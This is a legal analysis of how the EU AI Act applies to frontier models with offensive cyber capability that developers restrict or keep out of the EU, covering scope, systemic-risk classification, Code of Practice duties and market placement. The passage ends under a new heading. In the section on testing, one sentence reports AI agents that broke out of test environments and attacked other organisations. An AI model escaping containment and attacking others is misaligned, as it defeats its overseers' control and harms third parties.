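# The EU AI Act and frontier models with offensive cyber capabilities that are kept out of the EU

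## The AI Act, restricted cyber models and the question of reach

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act bans certain AI practices, sets requirements for AI systems in sensitive fields such as employment and law enforcement, and puts separate duties on suppliers of general-purpose AI models, which are large models that can write, program and answer questions on many subjects. Companies outside the Union must also comply if they have one of the links to the Union listed in the Act.

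Since April 2026, developers have released the models most capable of finding and exploiting software flaws only to users they have selected, and for a time US export controls also limited foreign access. A European company may therefore be unable to buy such a model, but the company probably runs much of the same software that the model searches for flaws. An attacker who obtained the model could use it against targets in Europe. It is not obvious whether the Act covers a model that its developer keeps out of the EU, or what the European Commission, the EU's executive body, could do if the developer broke the rules.

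### A law about products entering a market

The Act follows the pattern of EU legislation on toys, machinery and medical devices, which places obligations on a manufacturer when its product enters the Union market, wherever the factory is. A toy maker in Asia that ships to Europe has to meet the same safety requirements as a competitor in Milan, but if it never ships there it has no obligations under EU toy law, however dangerous its toys are.

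The AI Act uses the same trigger. "Placing on the market" means making an AI system or a general-purpose model available on the Union market for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity, for payment or free of charge. It is hard to say how much supply is enough to meet this definition when a model has a few dozen customers.

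The obligations for AI systems depend on how they are used. In its answers to companies' questions about the Act, the European Commission distinguishes prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties (such as chatbots) and all other systems, which carry no duties. When it prepared the proposal, it estimated that this last group would make up 85% of systems.

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, suppliers of these models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some models carry systemic risk, which is specific to the most capable models and can spread through the Union market at scale. Their suppliers must also test the models adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report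 serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The Act does not require a licence to release a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Providers of high-risk systems must complete a conformity assessment before sale, but the Act has no equivalent for these models. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, regards this as a gap and proposes that lawmakers add prior authorisation. As the law stands, the developer decides when and where to release, and that decision largely determines whether the Act's chapter on general-purpose models applies.

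### Models, systems and the companies responsible for them

A general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different applications. An AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. According to a recital in the Act's preamble, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

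According to the product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the US developer Anthropic runs its security product, Claude Security, on the Claude Mythos 5.2 model. Mythos 5.2 is the GPAI model, and Claude Security, which adds an interface and other software, is the AI system. The European Commission applies the same analysis to AI agents, which are programs that take actions in their environment. It considers that an agent will typically contain a GPAI model and also count as a system, since it usually has some form of interface. A hacking agent built on a restricted model would then be an AI system containing a GPAI model.

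The Act assigns most duties to either providers or deployers. A provider develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. If Anthropic sells Claude Security to a bank in Lyon, which runs it on the bank's own code, Anthropic is the provider of both the model and the system, and the bank is a deployer. If a firm in Tallinn builds its own scanner on a model that Anthropic supplies there, the firm is the provider of the scanner and Anthropic remains the provider of the model.

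Under the Act's definition, a company that develops a model but never places it on the Union market is not a provider of that model, so the duties for providers of GPAI models do not apply.

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises providers of GPAI models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, also gives it exclusive competence over most AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model. Claude Security would ordinarily fall in that group. National authorities supervise most other systems.

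### The wording of Article 2(1)

*Article 2* defines the Act's scope, mainly in the first three points of its first paragraph. The July 2026 amendments changed other parts of the article but not these points. The table quotes their operative words.

| | Whom it covers | Models or systems | Link with the Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point (a) | Providers, whether in the Union or "in a third country" | Both: "placing on the market or putting into service AI systems", and also "placing on the market general-purpose AI models" | The supply, or the putting into service, takes place "in the Union" |
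| Point (b) | "deployers of AI systems" | Systems only | The deployer has its establishment in the Union or is "located within the Union" |
| Point (c) | "providers and deployers of AI systems" in a third country | Systems only | "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union" |

GPAI models appear only in point (a), which covers them only when they are placed on the market. The criteria of "putting into service" and, under point (c), use of output in the Union apply only to AI systems. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use to a deployer or for the provider's own use in the Union. On a plain reading, then, the use of a model's output in Europe does not make its US developer subject to the model chapter if the model has never been placed on the Union market.

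The developer may still come under point (c) as the provider of a system, but this could have little effect, because the duties to evaluate a dangerous model and reduce its risks are in the chapter on models. If the Act covers a system because of its output, only the duties for that system's risk category apply, and for many systems there are none. Similarly, point (b) covers a European company that uses a foreign scanning tool, but the company's duties as a deployer depend on what kind of system the tool is.

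### The Guidelines and the Code of Practice

Two further documents from July 2025 fill in the model chapter, and neither has the force of the Act itself.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) (the GPAI Guidelines) explain when the Commission considers a model to be general-purpose, who its provider is and when it is on the market. On market placement, the Commission also refers to its *Blue Guide*, a general handbook on EU product rules. The GPAI Guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, subject to an assessment of each case. A provider that disagrees with the Commission's reading may therefore have to persuade the Court.

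The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Providers can follow it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. For signatories, the European Commission will focus on checking whether they adhere to the Code, and it may treat their commitments as a mitigating factor when setting fines. It expects other providers to explain how they comply, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

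However, the Code has little legal weight. Complying with it does not give a provider a presumption of conformity with the law, as complying with a harmonised standard (a technical standard that European standards bodies develop at the Commission's request) would. In the 2026 amendments, the European Union described codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and withdrew the Commission's power to give the Code general validity through an implementing act.

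Anthropic has signed the Code, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*. The company has therefore undertaken to meet its obligations in the way the Code describes. Whether a particular model creates any obligations depends on the Act's scope, which the Code does not change.

### The timetable

The duties of GPAI providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, request corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It used the first of these powers in late August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

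The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but left the dates for GPAI models unchanged. A model that first reached the Union market in April 2026 would therefore have been subject to the full set of duties from its first day, although the Commission could not yet penalise a breach. However, the European Commission stated in the GPAI Guidelines that from August 2026 it would use fines against any provider that was still not fully compliant.

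### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model of this kind, Claude Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as a general-purpose model that could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported that over a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws previously unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel into an attack that turned ordinary user access into full control of the computer.

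Anthropic limited access to the model to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own products and in open-source code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and set a price for use after that. Participants could reach the model through Anthropic's own interface or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The free credits matter little to the legal analysis, since supply in the course of a commercial activity counts under the Act whether or not the customer pays.

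The company limited access because the model could be misused. It expected such capabilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to fix important software first. It also wanted time to develop safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs.

Anthropic has since widened access. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company reported that its roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. It extended the programme to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. In October it opened three tiers of vetted access to security teams that apply.

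Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable comes from a line developed for broader release, and its safeguards block or limit work in risky areas. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos. If Fable 5.2 is on the Union market, one could argue that the Mythos model is there too, under another name and with some of its abilities restricted.

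### Three kinds of restriction

Accounts of Mythos often run together three ways of limiting access, which have different legal consequences.

Project Glasswing is an example of release to vetted users only. The developer decides who may use the model based on what they do and how far it trusts them. These criteria need not depend on location, so a vetted organisation could be in Frankfurt or Seattle. If a vetted organisation is in the EU, the developer may have supplied the Union market even though it turned almost everyone else away.

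With a territorial block, the developer refuses access to users in a given place, for instance by rejecting connections from European internet addresses or by excluding the Union in its contracts. The contractual exclusion may matter more legally. A technical block stops users in Europe from logging in, but it does little to stop a company elsewhere from building the model into a product and selling that product in Europe. Under the GPAI Guidelines, if the developer clearly excludes the Union market, including integration into products for sale there, that company can become the provider of the model in place of the developer.

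A government's export controls can make it unlawful for a developer to supply European customers, even if the developer is willing to. In June 2026 US controls made Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, unavailable altogether for a time, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations after the government approved. Such an order may keep a model off the Union market as effectively as a block by the developer, but it does not mean the developer has decided to exclude the Union.

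Selective access is easy to mistake for a geo-block. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by lawyers at an international firm, raises the question of the Act's reach using the example of a model "geo-blocked in the EU". Anthropic's April announcement contains no such block. Anthropic selected organisations, and the partners it named at launch were American. The practical result was much the same for a European company without access, but not yet admitting any European users is different from excluding the EU.

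### Making rules and enforcing them

A state, or the Union acting for its members, can make rules about conduct abroad if that conduct has a sufficient connection with its territory. Such rules are common in product law, competition law and data protection. But officials need another state's consent to enforce them on its territory, for example by searching an office, seizing documents or collecting a fine.

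The AI Act extends its rules to companies in third countries through points (a) and (c) of Article 2(1), and the Commission calculates the maximum fine from worldwide turnover. But under the 2026 amendments, AI Office officials investigating AI systems may enter a company's premises, examine its records and question its staff only if the premises are "located in the Union". The Act partly makes up for this limit by requiring a GPAI provider from a third country to appoint an authorised representative in the Union before it places a model on the market. A developer that has kept its model out of the Union has no such duty for that model, so the Commission is likely to have the least leverage in the cases where it is also most doubtful that the Act applies.

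The Act's effect on a restricted cyber model therefore depends on four questions. The first is whether the model is on the Union market, given that its vetted users may include a few in Europe or none. If it is not, the second is whether anyone uses its output in the Union, and whether that brings the model's developer under the Act or only the provider of the system around it. CMS considers it unclear whether the Act would cover a model that is blocked in the Union but used to hack systems there. The third is whether testing counts. Article 2(8) excludes testing before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. This question has already come up in practice. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission plans to open proceedings over AI agents that broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations,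 though a spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information. The fourth is whether the Commission can act on a breach when the developer, its staff and its computers are in the United States.

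## When offensive cyber capability makes a model a systemic risk

The duties that could limit the danger from a model able to break into computer networks apply only to models with systemic risk. Whether a restricted cyber model belongs in that category is a separate question from whether it is on the Union market, because the criteria differ.

### The definition of systemic risk

Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain.

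High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced GPAI models, and the European Commission expects the required level to rise as models improve. A model that outperforms almost all others at finding and exploiting software flaws should pass this test easily, but the test suits cyber risk less well over time. If a developer released a model in 2028 with the skills that Mythos Preview had in April 2026, it might no longer rank among the most advanced, but it could still do the same damage to unpatched software.

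The reference to the Union market gives the definition a territorial element separate from the scope rules in Article 2. Suppose a developer supplies its model to fifty vetted companies, all outside the Union. The model would probably not have a significant impact through reach. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, links reach to the model itself and mentions the number of business and end users as a criterion, and this model has no users in Europe. Some of the companies may use it to repair operating systems or browsers that most European firms use, but then the repaired software reaches Europe, not the model.

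Foreseeable harm is a better argument that the model is a systemic risk. The definition does not require harm to have occurred or the model to be in the Union. If someone stole the model, or an employee of one of the fifty companies misused it, they could attack European hospitals as easily as American ones. The developer could hardly call this unforeseeable if it had restricted access because it feared misuse.

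It is harder to show that the harm can spread across the value chain. The Commission uses "AI value chain" for the businesses that develop models and build on them, so fifty companies that only run the model on their own code form a short chain. On a broader reading, it would be enough for the harm to spread through software that many businesses share. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives this reading some support. It lists the potential for a few actors or events to cause disproportionate harm as a typical feature of systemic risk, but it also keeps spread across the value chain as an essential condition.

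A model with no European users could therefore plausibly meet the definition. Meeting it would not in itself bring the developer under the Act, because Article 2 separately defines who the Act covers.

### Training compute and designation

A model's classification does not depend directly on this definition. Under Article 51, a GPAI model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Neither condition mentions the Union market.

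The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute, the total number of calculations used to train it, exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The amendments of July 2026 did not change this threshold.

According to the European Commission, developers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of unpublished synthetic training data. They can leave out compute for safety tests and failed experiments. If they distil a model, meaning they train it on the outputs of a larger "parent" model, they can also leave out the compute used to train the parent. A developer could therefore distil a restricted cyber model into a smaller one that keeps much of its skill but might stay below the threshold.

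Passing the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities, and a model below it can still have them. The Act leaves it to the Commission to add benchmarks for measuring these capabilities. Until it does, the Commission considers that only compute can trigger the presumption and the resulting duty to notify.

The Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII, which according to Recital 111 include the quality or size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. These criteria can conflict for a restricted cyber model, which may be highly autonomous and have powerful tools but very few users. A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider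 a designation after six months.

A model must be general-purpose before the Commission can designate it. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, show how this requirement can exclude a potentially dangerous model. The smallest version of ESM3, a family of protein-design models, took about 10^24 FLOP to train. This is ten times the amount at which the Commission normally considers a model general-purpose, but ESM3 does not produce human language, which is part of the same test. They conclude that the Act does not appear to regulate ESM3 meaningfully, although they think the model could help with several steps in making a biological weapon.

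A model trained only to find software flaws could fall into a similar gap. The Commission counts computer code as text, so the model would meet the language criterion, but it would not be general-purpose if it could do nothing else competently. The best-known cyber models are not this narrow. Mondaq attributes Mythos's strength in cybersecurity to its broader ability to understand and modify complex software.

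### Notification before a model is on the market

*Article 52* requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Because developers allocate computing resources long before training ends, the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts, and to notify it at that point if the estimate exceeds the threshold.

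This creates a difficulty with the word "provider", since a company becomes the provider of a model only by placing it on the market. The Commission resolves it by looking at the developer's plans. It expects notice from companies that train a model "with a view to placing" it on the Union market, and its answers on GPAI models also refer to models that are to be placed there. On this reading, a developer that intends to sell only in the United States would have no duty to notify. It is unclear whether a developer that has not yet decided must notify, which may give developers a reason to delay the decision.

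The wording on designation is broader. If the Commission becomes aware of a GPAI model with systemic risk that it has not been notified of, it "may decide to designate it". The provision does not require the model to be on the Union market. The Act's definition of a GPAI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. That exclusion would cover a model still in the laboratory, but it fits less well with one that paying customers in the United States already use. On the wording alone, the Commission could perhaps designate such a model.

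However, designation would have little immediate effect because the duties fall on providers and the model would have none in the Union. CMS also believes the Commission could probably designate Mythos without evaluating it, but considers this unlikely to be productive. The main result might be an entry in the list of systemic-risk models that the Commission must publish. This could put some pressure on the developer and would clarify the model's status if it were later released in Europe.

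### Contesting the classification

When a provider notifies the Commission of a model, it can argue that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. It can use benchmark results or forecasts to argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests, but it bears the burden of proof. The duties still apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider.

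A provider can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risk. For example, a developer with fifty vetted customers, two of them in the Union, might argue that its model lacks the significant impact on the Union market that the definition of systemic risk requires. But the European Commission does not accept existing or planned mitigations as a reason to exclude a model from the category. The Code treats vetted access as a mitigation, so the Commission would probably reject an argument based on the small number of customers. A developer that had few customers for purely commercial reasons would have a slightly stronger argument, though it would still have to address foreseeable harm.

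### Cyber offence in the preamble and the Code

Offensive cyber capability is one of the few specific dangers that the Act's preamble links to systemic risk. Recital 110, as Farrell quotes it, refers to ways a model can enable "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use". Recitals do not create obligations, but courts use them to interpret the articles, and this one makes it hard to argue that hacking ability falls outside the concept of systemic risk.

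The Code (Samwald et al.) makes cyber offence one of four risks that signatories must always assess. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence covers the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. A model can contribute by significantly lowering barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing the potential impact of their operations.

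A model may increase the impact of attacks by helping experienced attackers work faster, without making attacks possible for beginners, so the two effects need different evidence. Allowing only security professionals to use a model reduces the danger from beginners but does less to stop an expert who misuses authorised access.

### What providers of these models must do

Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk have extra duties to evaluate the models, mitigate risks, report incidents and maintain security. They must assess the risks "at Union level", according to the European Commission, and must consider risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The Act does not prescribe particular tests or safeguards. Most of the detail is in the Code, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers far more demanding than current industry practice.

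Signatories commit to testing what a model can do when evaluators use tools and effort similar to those of a realistic attacker. Samwald and colleagues say evaluators should have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. If a developer sells the same model with stronger safeguards to the public and weaker ones to vetted users, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos, testing only the public version would not be enough. Signatories must normally also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already found safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators.

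The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It defines risk tiers in advance, based on what a model can do, and allows a safety margin for errors in the assessment. It may proceed with development, sale or use only if the risk is acceptable, and it must give the AI Office a report with its reasons by the time the model reaches the market. Because the signatory sets its own tiers, the AI Office has to judge whether they are strict enough.

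A signatory must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Act's general definition of a serious incident covers harm such as a death or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission also counts serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model itself, including the theft of its parameters, the numerical values that determine how it behaves. An attacker with a copy of the parameters could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

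The signatory names the attackers it will secure the model against. These must include insiders, as well as outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. The Code does not expressly mention states, whose intelligence services could do far more, but signatories must also take into account other attackers they should expect. For a leading cyber model, it would be hard to leave states out.

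### Vetted access as a mitigation

The Code's examples of safety mitigations include limiting access to vetted users, expanding it gradually as the developer learns from monitoring, and not releasing the model's parameters for download at first. According to Mondaq, Anthropic appears to be doing this with Mythos. On this view, Project Glasswing is both a voluntary precaution and a way to comply with the Act.

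The label does not make vetting sufficient. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires mitigations to suit the way the developer releases the model and to withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. A signatory has to show that its vetting works, for example that a customer cannot pass on its login details. It must also keep monitoring the model after release and give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer that has withheld the model from almost everyone else may be reluctant to give evaluators this access.

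If the risk is not acceptable, the Code's remedies include restricting the model, withdrawing it or not making it available on the Union market. A developer could therefore follow the Code by keeping a dangerous model out of the EU, while selling it elsewhere and avoiding most provider duties. The Code also allows further development and use only if the risk is acceptable, but the Commission would struggle to rely on this against a company that is not the model's provider under the Act.

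### Evidence of the capability

The most detailed independent results for Mythos Preview come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI published them within six days of Anthropic's announcement. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. According to CMS, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was the first model to complete the whole attack.

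This test is closer to a real intrusion than most benchmarks, because a model has to use what it gains at one step in the next. AISI concluded that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, work that would take human professionals days. But the network was a simulation with weaknesses for the model to find, so the result does not show how often the model would succeed against an organisation with well-maintained systems and staff who detect and respond to intruders. The average is also hard to translate into harm, since an attack that stops at step 22 might have achieved a great deal or nothing of value.

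*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, reports that Mythos Preview completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time in separate AISI tests. Two years earlier, according to AISI, the best models could barely manage tasks for beginners. These tasks measure skill under controlled conditions and normally have a solution, whereas a real attacker does not know in advance whether the target has a usable weakness.

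Models other than Mythos have improved rapidly too. CEPS cites results from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks from Stanford University, on which the success rate of AI agents, excluding Mythos, rose from 5% to 96% in about two years. This suggests that strong performance on such tasks is no longer confined to one restricted model, but a benchmark on which agents score 96% can hardly distinguish between the strongest models. In April 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which Farrell describes as similarly capable to Mythos and far less restricted.

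The evidence from real software comes mainly from flaws that Project Glasswing's partners reported. These show that the model is useful on software people rely on, but the partners were often searching their own products, with code and expertise that an outside attacker may lack. Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. Anthropic and its partners have an interest in presenting the programme as a success.

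There is less evidence on whether the model lowers barriers for beginners. Mondaq mentions a claim that people without formal security training used Mythos to find flaws and build working exploits. A controlled comparison of beginners with and without the model would be more informative, and the Code lists such "human uplift studies" among the methods signatories can use.

The test results are probably sufficient for classification, which requires capabilities comparable to those of the most advanced models but does not require proof of a successful attack. CMS sees little realistic doubt that Mythos has systemic risk. The results are much less adequate for deciding whether that risk is acceptable, because that depends on how attackers and defenders behave outside the test. Developers have also released newer models since AISI tested Mythos Preview, so its figures probably understate what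 the best models can now do.

### Whether training compute is the right trigger

The case for a compute threshold is largely practical. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that compute is essential for training and can be measured objectively, and that regulators can use an estimate before training and verify it afterwards. More compute also generally means better performance, though with occasional surprising leaps. Hacking ability, by contrast, can't be tested until there is a model, and by then a thief could already steal it.

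Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the systemic-risk threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models were likely to exceed it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. If the threshold stays the same, the systemic-risk category could include many models well behind the most advanced ones. That would fit poorly with the Commission's description of the Safety and Security chapter as relevant only to a "small number" of providers.

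For cyber risk, missing a dangerous model is more worrying than catching a harmless one. Fine-tuning can make a model considerably better at a particular task with relatively little extra compute. *Training Compute Thresholds (2024)* acknowledges that such enhancements can significantly increase capabilities, but recommends counting only the main training run because this is more practical. The Act also counts the later stages, but a small model that is exceptionally good at hacking could still fall below 10^25 FLOP. Training compute also doesn't reflect whether a developer releases the model with strict safeguards or none, or whether it connects the model to hacking tools.

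Raising the threshold would leave fewer ordinary models in the category, but it could also remove older models that are still dangerous. The Act measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models, so the Commission might then struggle to justify including an older model on its capabilities alone. A better option would be to combine a higher compute threshold with a benchmark for cyber capability, which the Commission can add by delegated act under Article 51. The benchmark would need regular replacement, as the results on Cybench show, and developers might try to train models to score just below the limit.

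Verification is also a problem when the developer is abroad. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses methods such as protecting whistleblowers, monitoring large computing clusters and comparing different estimates of compute. A developer that sells in Europe has reasons to cooperate with such checks. If a developer keeps its model out of the Union, the Commission may have to rely on published information, and the developer of a restricted model can decide how much to publish.

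The dispute matters less for Mythos than for the models that follow it, because a leading model can qualify as a systemic risk on its capabilities, whatever its training compute. CMS reports fears that models with downloadable parameters could reach similar capabilities within six months. Some of these could be smaller and cheaper to train, and the Commission might have to find and designate them one by one, when anyone in Europe could already download them.

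## What counts as placing a model on the Union market

Nearly all the duties in the Act's chapter on models depend on the developer placing the model on the Union market, so a developer can train a model with obvious systemic risk and still have almost no obligations under that chapter. Under Articles 3(9) and 3(10), a developer places a model on the market when it first supplies it there commercially, even free of charge. The definition closely follows the one in older product law, so there is plenty of guidance on it, though most of that guidance concerns physical goods.

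### Supply in the course of a commercial activity

Under the older definition, as the European Commission explains it in its 2022 *Blue Guide*, a supply requires an offer or agreement between at least two persons to transfer ownership, possession or another right in a finished product. The transfer can be a sale, loan, lease or gift, the agreement can be verbal, and the product need not physically change hands. An offer to make something to order does not count until the product exists. On this basis, a developer that signs contracts for a model still in training has not yet placed it on the market.

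The Commission also lists activities that do not count as placing on the market, including making a product for one's own use, handing over pre-production units for testing, and demonstrating a product at a trade fair under controlled conditions (expert operators and little contact with the public). Developers of restricted models may try to rely on the testing exception, since they sometimes call the first release a preview.

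An activity is commercial if it takes place in a business-related context. The Commission considers how regular the supplies are, what the product is and what the supplier intends, and it would not normally count occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists. A company whose business is selling access to AI models would find it hard to argue that supplying one of them falls outside this context.

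The supply must also be for distribution or use in the Union. The Commission does not count goods as placed on the Union market if a European manufacturer buys them to build into a product for export, such as a component for a machine bound for Brazil. But engineers in Stuttgart who use an AI model to design that machine are using the model in the Union, so the exception for exports would probably not help the model's developer.

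### Offers aimed at the Union

It is harder to say when a seller abroad is supplying the Union market. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this in *L'Oréal v eBay*, a 2011 trade mark case about goods listed on eBay's British website, some of which were in Hong Kong. The court rejected eBay's argument that L'Oréal could not rely on EU trade mark rights against goods in a third country that might never reach the EU. It held that EU trade mark rules apply to offers that target consumers in the EU, wherever the seller, the server or the goods are, because online sellers could otherwise avoid the rules by staying abroad.

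However, being able to open the website in the EU is not enough. National courts have to look for signs that the seller is targeting people in the EU, and the CJEU considered the list of places the seller will ship to particularly important.

EU product law now uses a similar test. According to the European Commission (2024), a regulation on market surveillance introduced a legal presumption that a product is available on the market if the offer targets end users in the Union. Relevant signs include delivery areas, languages and payment options. Article 74 of the AI Act extends that regulation to AI systems but not to GPAI models, so the presumption applies to a model only by analogy. The analogy has some official support because the Commission refers to the *Blue Guide* in its guidance on when a model is on the market.

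### Differences between goods and hosted models

Most leading models stay on computers under the developer's control, and customers' software sends them requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API). Customers acquire neither ownership nor possession of the model, and a right to send requests is hardly the kind of property right that the Commission has in mind for goods. However, Recital 97 in the Act's preamble lists APIs among the ways of placing a model on the market, along with software libraries, downloads and physical copies.

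Delivery is also less useful as evidence for models than for goods. When someone in the EU orders goods from a seller abroad, the Commission regards physical delivery as conclusive proof that the goods are on the Union market. When a bank in Milan uses a model hosted in Virginia, nothing is physically delivered. The developer sees an internet address, an account and payment details. These may point to different countries if the bank pays through London and its staff connect through a US data centre.

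The most important difference is that product law applies to each individual item. A manufacturer places each item on the market once, so selling one toaster in Spain does not place the next one on the market. An AI developer has a single model that serves every customer. The European Commission also treats it as the same model from the start of its main training run through all the developer's later work, including fine-tuning after release. The first customer in the EU may therefore bring the duties into effect for the whole model, including later versions. A developer that then stops serving the EU has still placed the model on the market, and the chapter on models has no express rule on when its duties end.

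### The Commission's examples

The European Commission's GPAI Guidelines give nine examples of placing a model on the market. Eight expressly refer to the Union market. In these, a developer supplies the model through a software library, an API, a public repository for download, a physical copy or a cloud computing service, copies it onto a customer's own servers, or builds it into a website chatbot or a mobile app. The ninth is a developer's use of a model for certain internal processes.

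Most of the references to the Union market were added after the consultation draft. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the Guidelines with that draft, notes that the draft did not consistently specify the Union market. It describes every example in the final text as specific to the EU, but the example on internal processes is not. Under the draft, someone could have argued that offering a model through an API anywhere in the world counted as placing it on the market. That argument would have been weak because Article 3(9) itself refers to the Union market, and the final wording makes it weaker.

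The examples do not settle the difficult cases, and the Commission requires a case-by-case assessment. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* says the examples are not sufficient in themselves and leave important questions unanswered. None of the examples mentions a minimum number of customers, a block that some EU users evade, or access only for testing.

### A blocked API and users with VPNs

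Suppose a US developer sells access to its model through an API and rejects connections from EU internet addresses. Some people in the EU still connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their connection appear to come from another country.

The closest authority is the CJEU's July 2026 copyright judgment in *Anne Frank Fonds v Anne Frank Stichting*. A Belgian association had published Anne Frank's manuscripts online free of charge. The manuscripts were out of copyright in Belgium, but part of her work remains protected in the Netherlands until 2037, so the association blocked Dutch internet addresses. It also made other visitors declare they were in a country where the manuscripts were out of copyright. The copyright holder sued, and the Dutch Supreme Court asked the CJEU whether it mattered that readers could get round the block with a VPN.

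The CJEU held that a state-of-the-art geo-block can be effective even if people can circumvent it, and that a publisher using an effective block does not communicate the work to the Dutch public. If the block is not effective, the publisher is responsible, not the VPN provider. The court dismissed the visitors' declaration as a safeguard because it depended entirely on their honesty. It left the Dutch court to decide whether this block was state of the art.

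By analogy, a developer that effectively geo-blocks the Union has shown that it does not intend to supply it, even if a few users get around the block with a VPN. The targeting test in *L'Oréal* supports the same conclusion, since the developer did not aim its offer at those users.

The Commission could reply that the CJEU was balancing copyright against the public's freedom to read works in countries where copyright had expired. The court accepted that a login or subscription might protect the copyright holder better, but did not require one because this would have deprived the public of free access. A commercial API already requires an account and usually a means of payment. The court also wanted judges to compare the cost and practicality of the available measures, and checking billing addresses would cost the API's developer very little. Blocking EU IP addresses might therefore not be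 enough on its own.

The developer probably has the better case if it blocks EU IP addresses and refuses accounts with EU billing details. It would lose that advantage if it kept serving a company after seeing a French tax number on the invoices, because it would then have knowingly agreed to supply a French customer.

### One vetted customer in France

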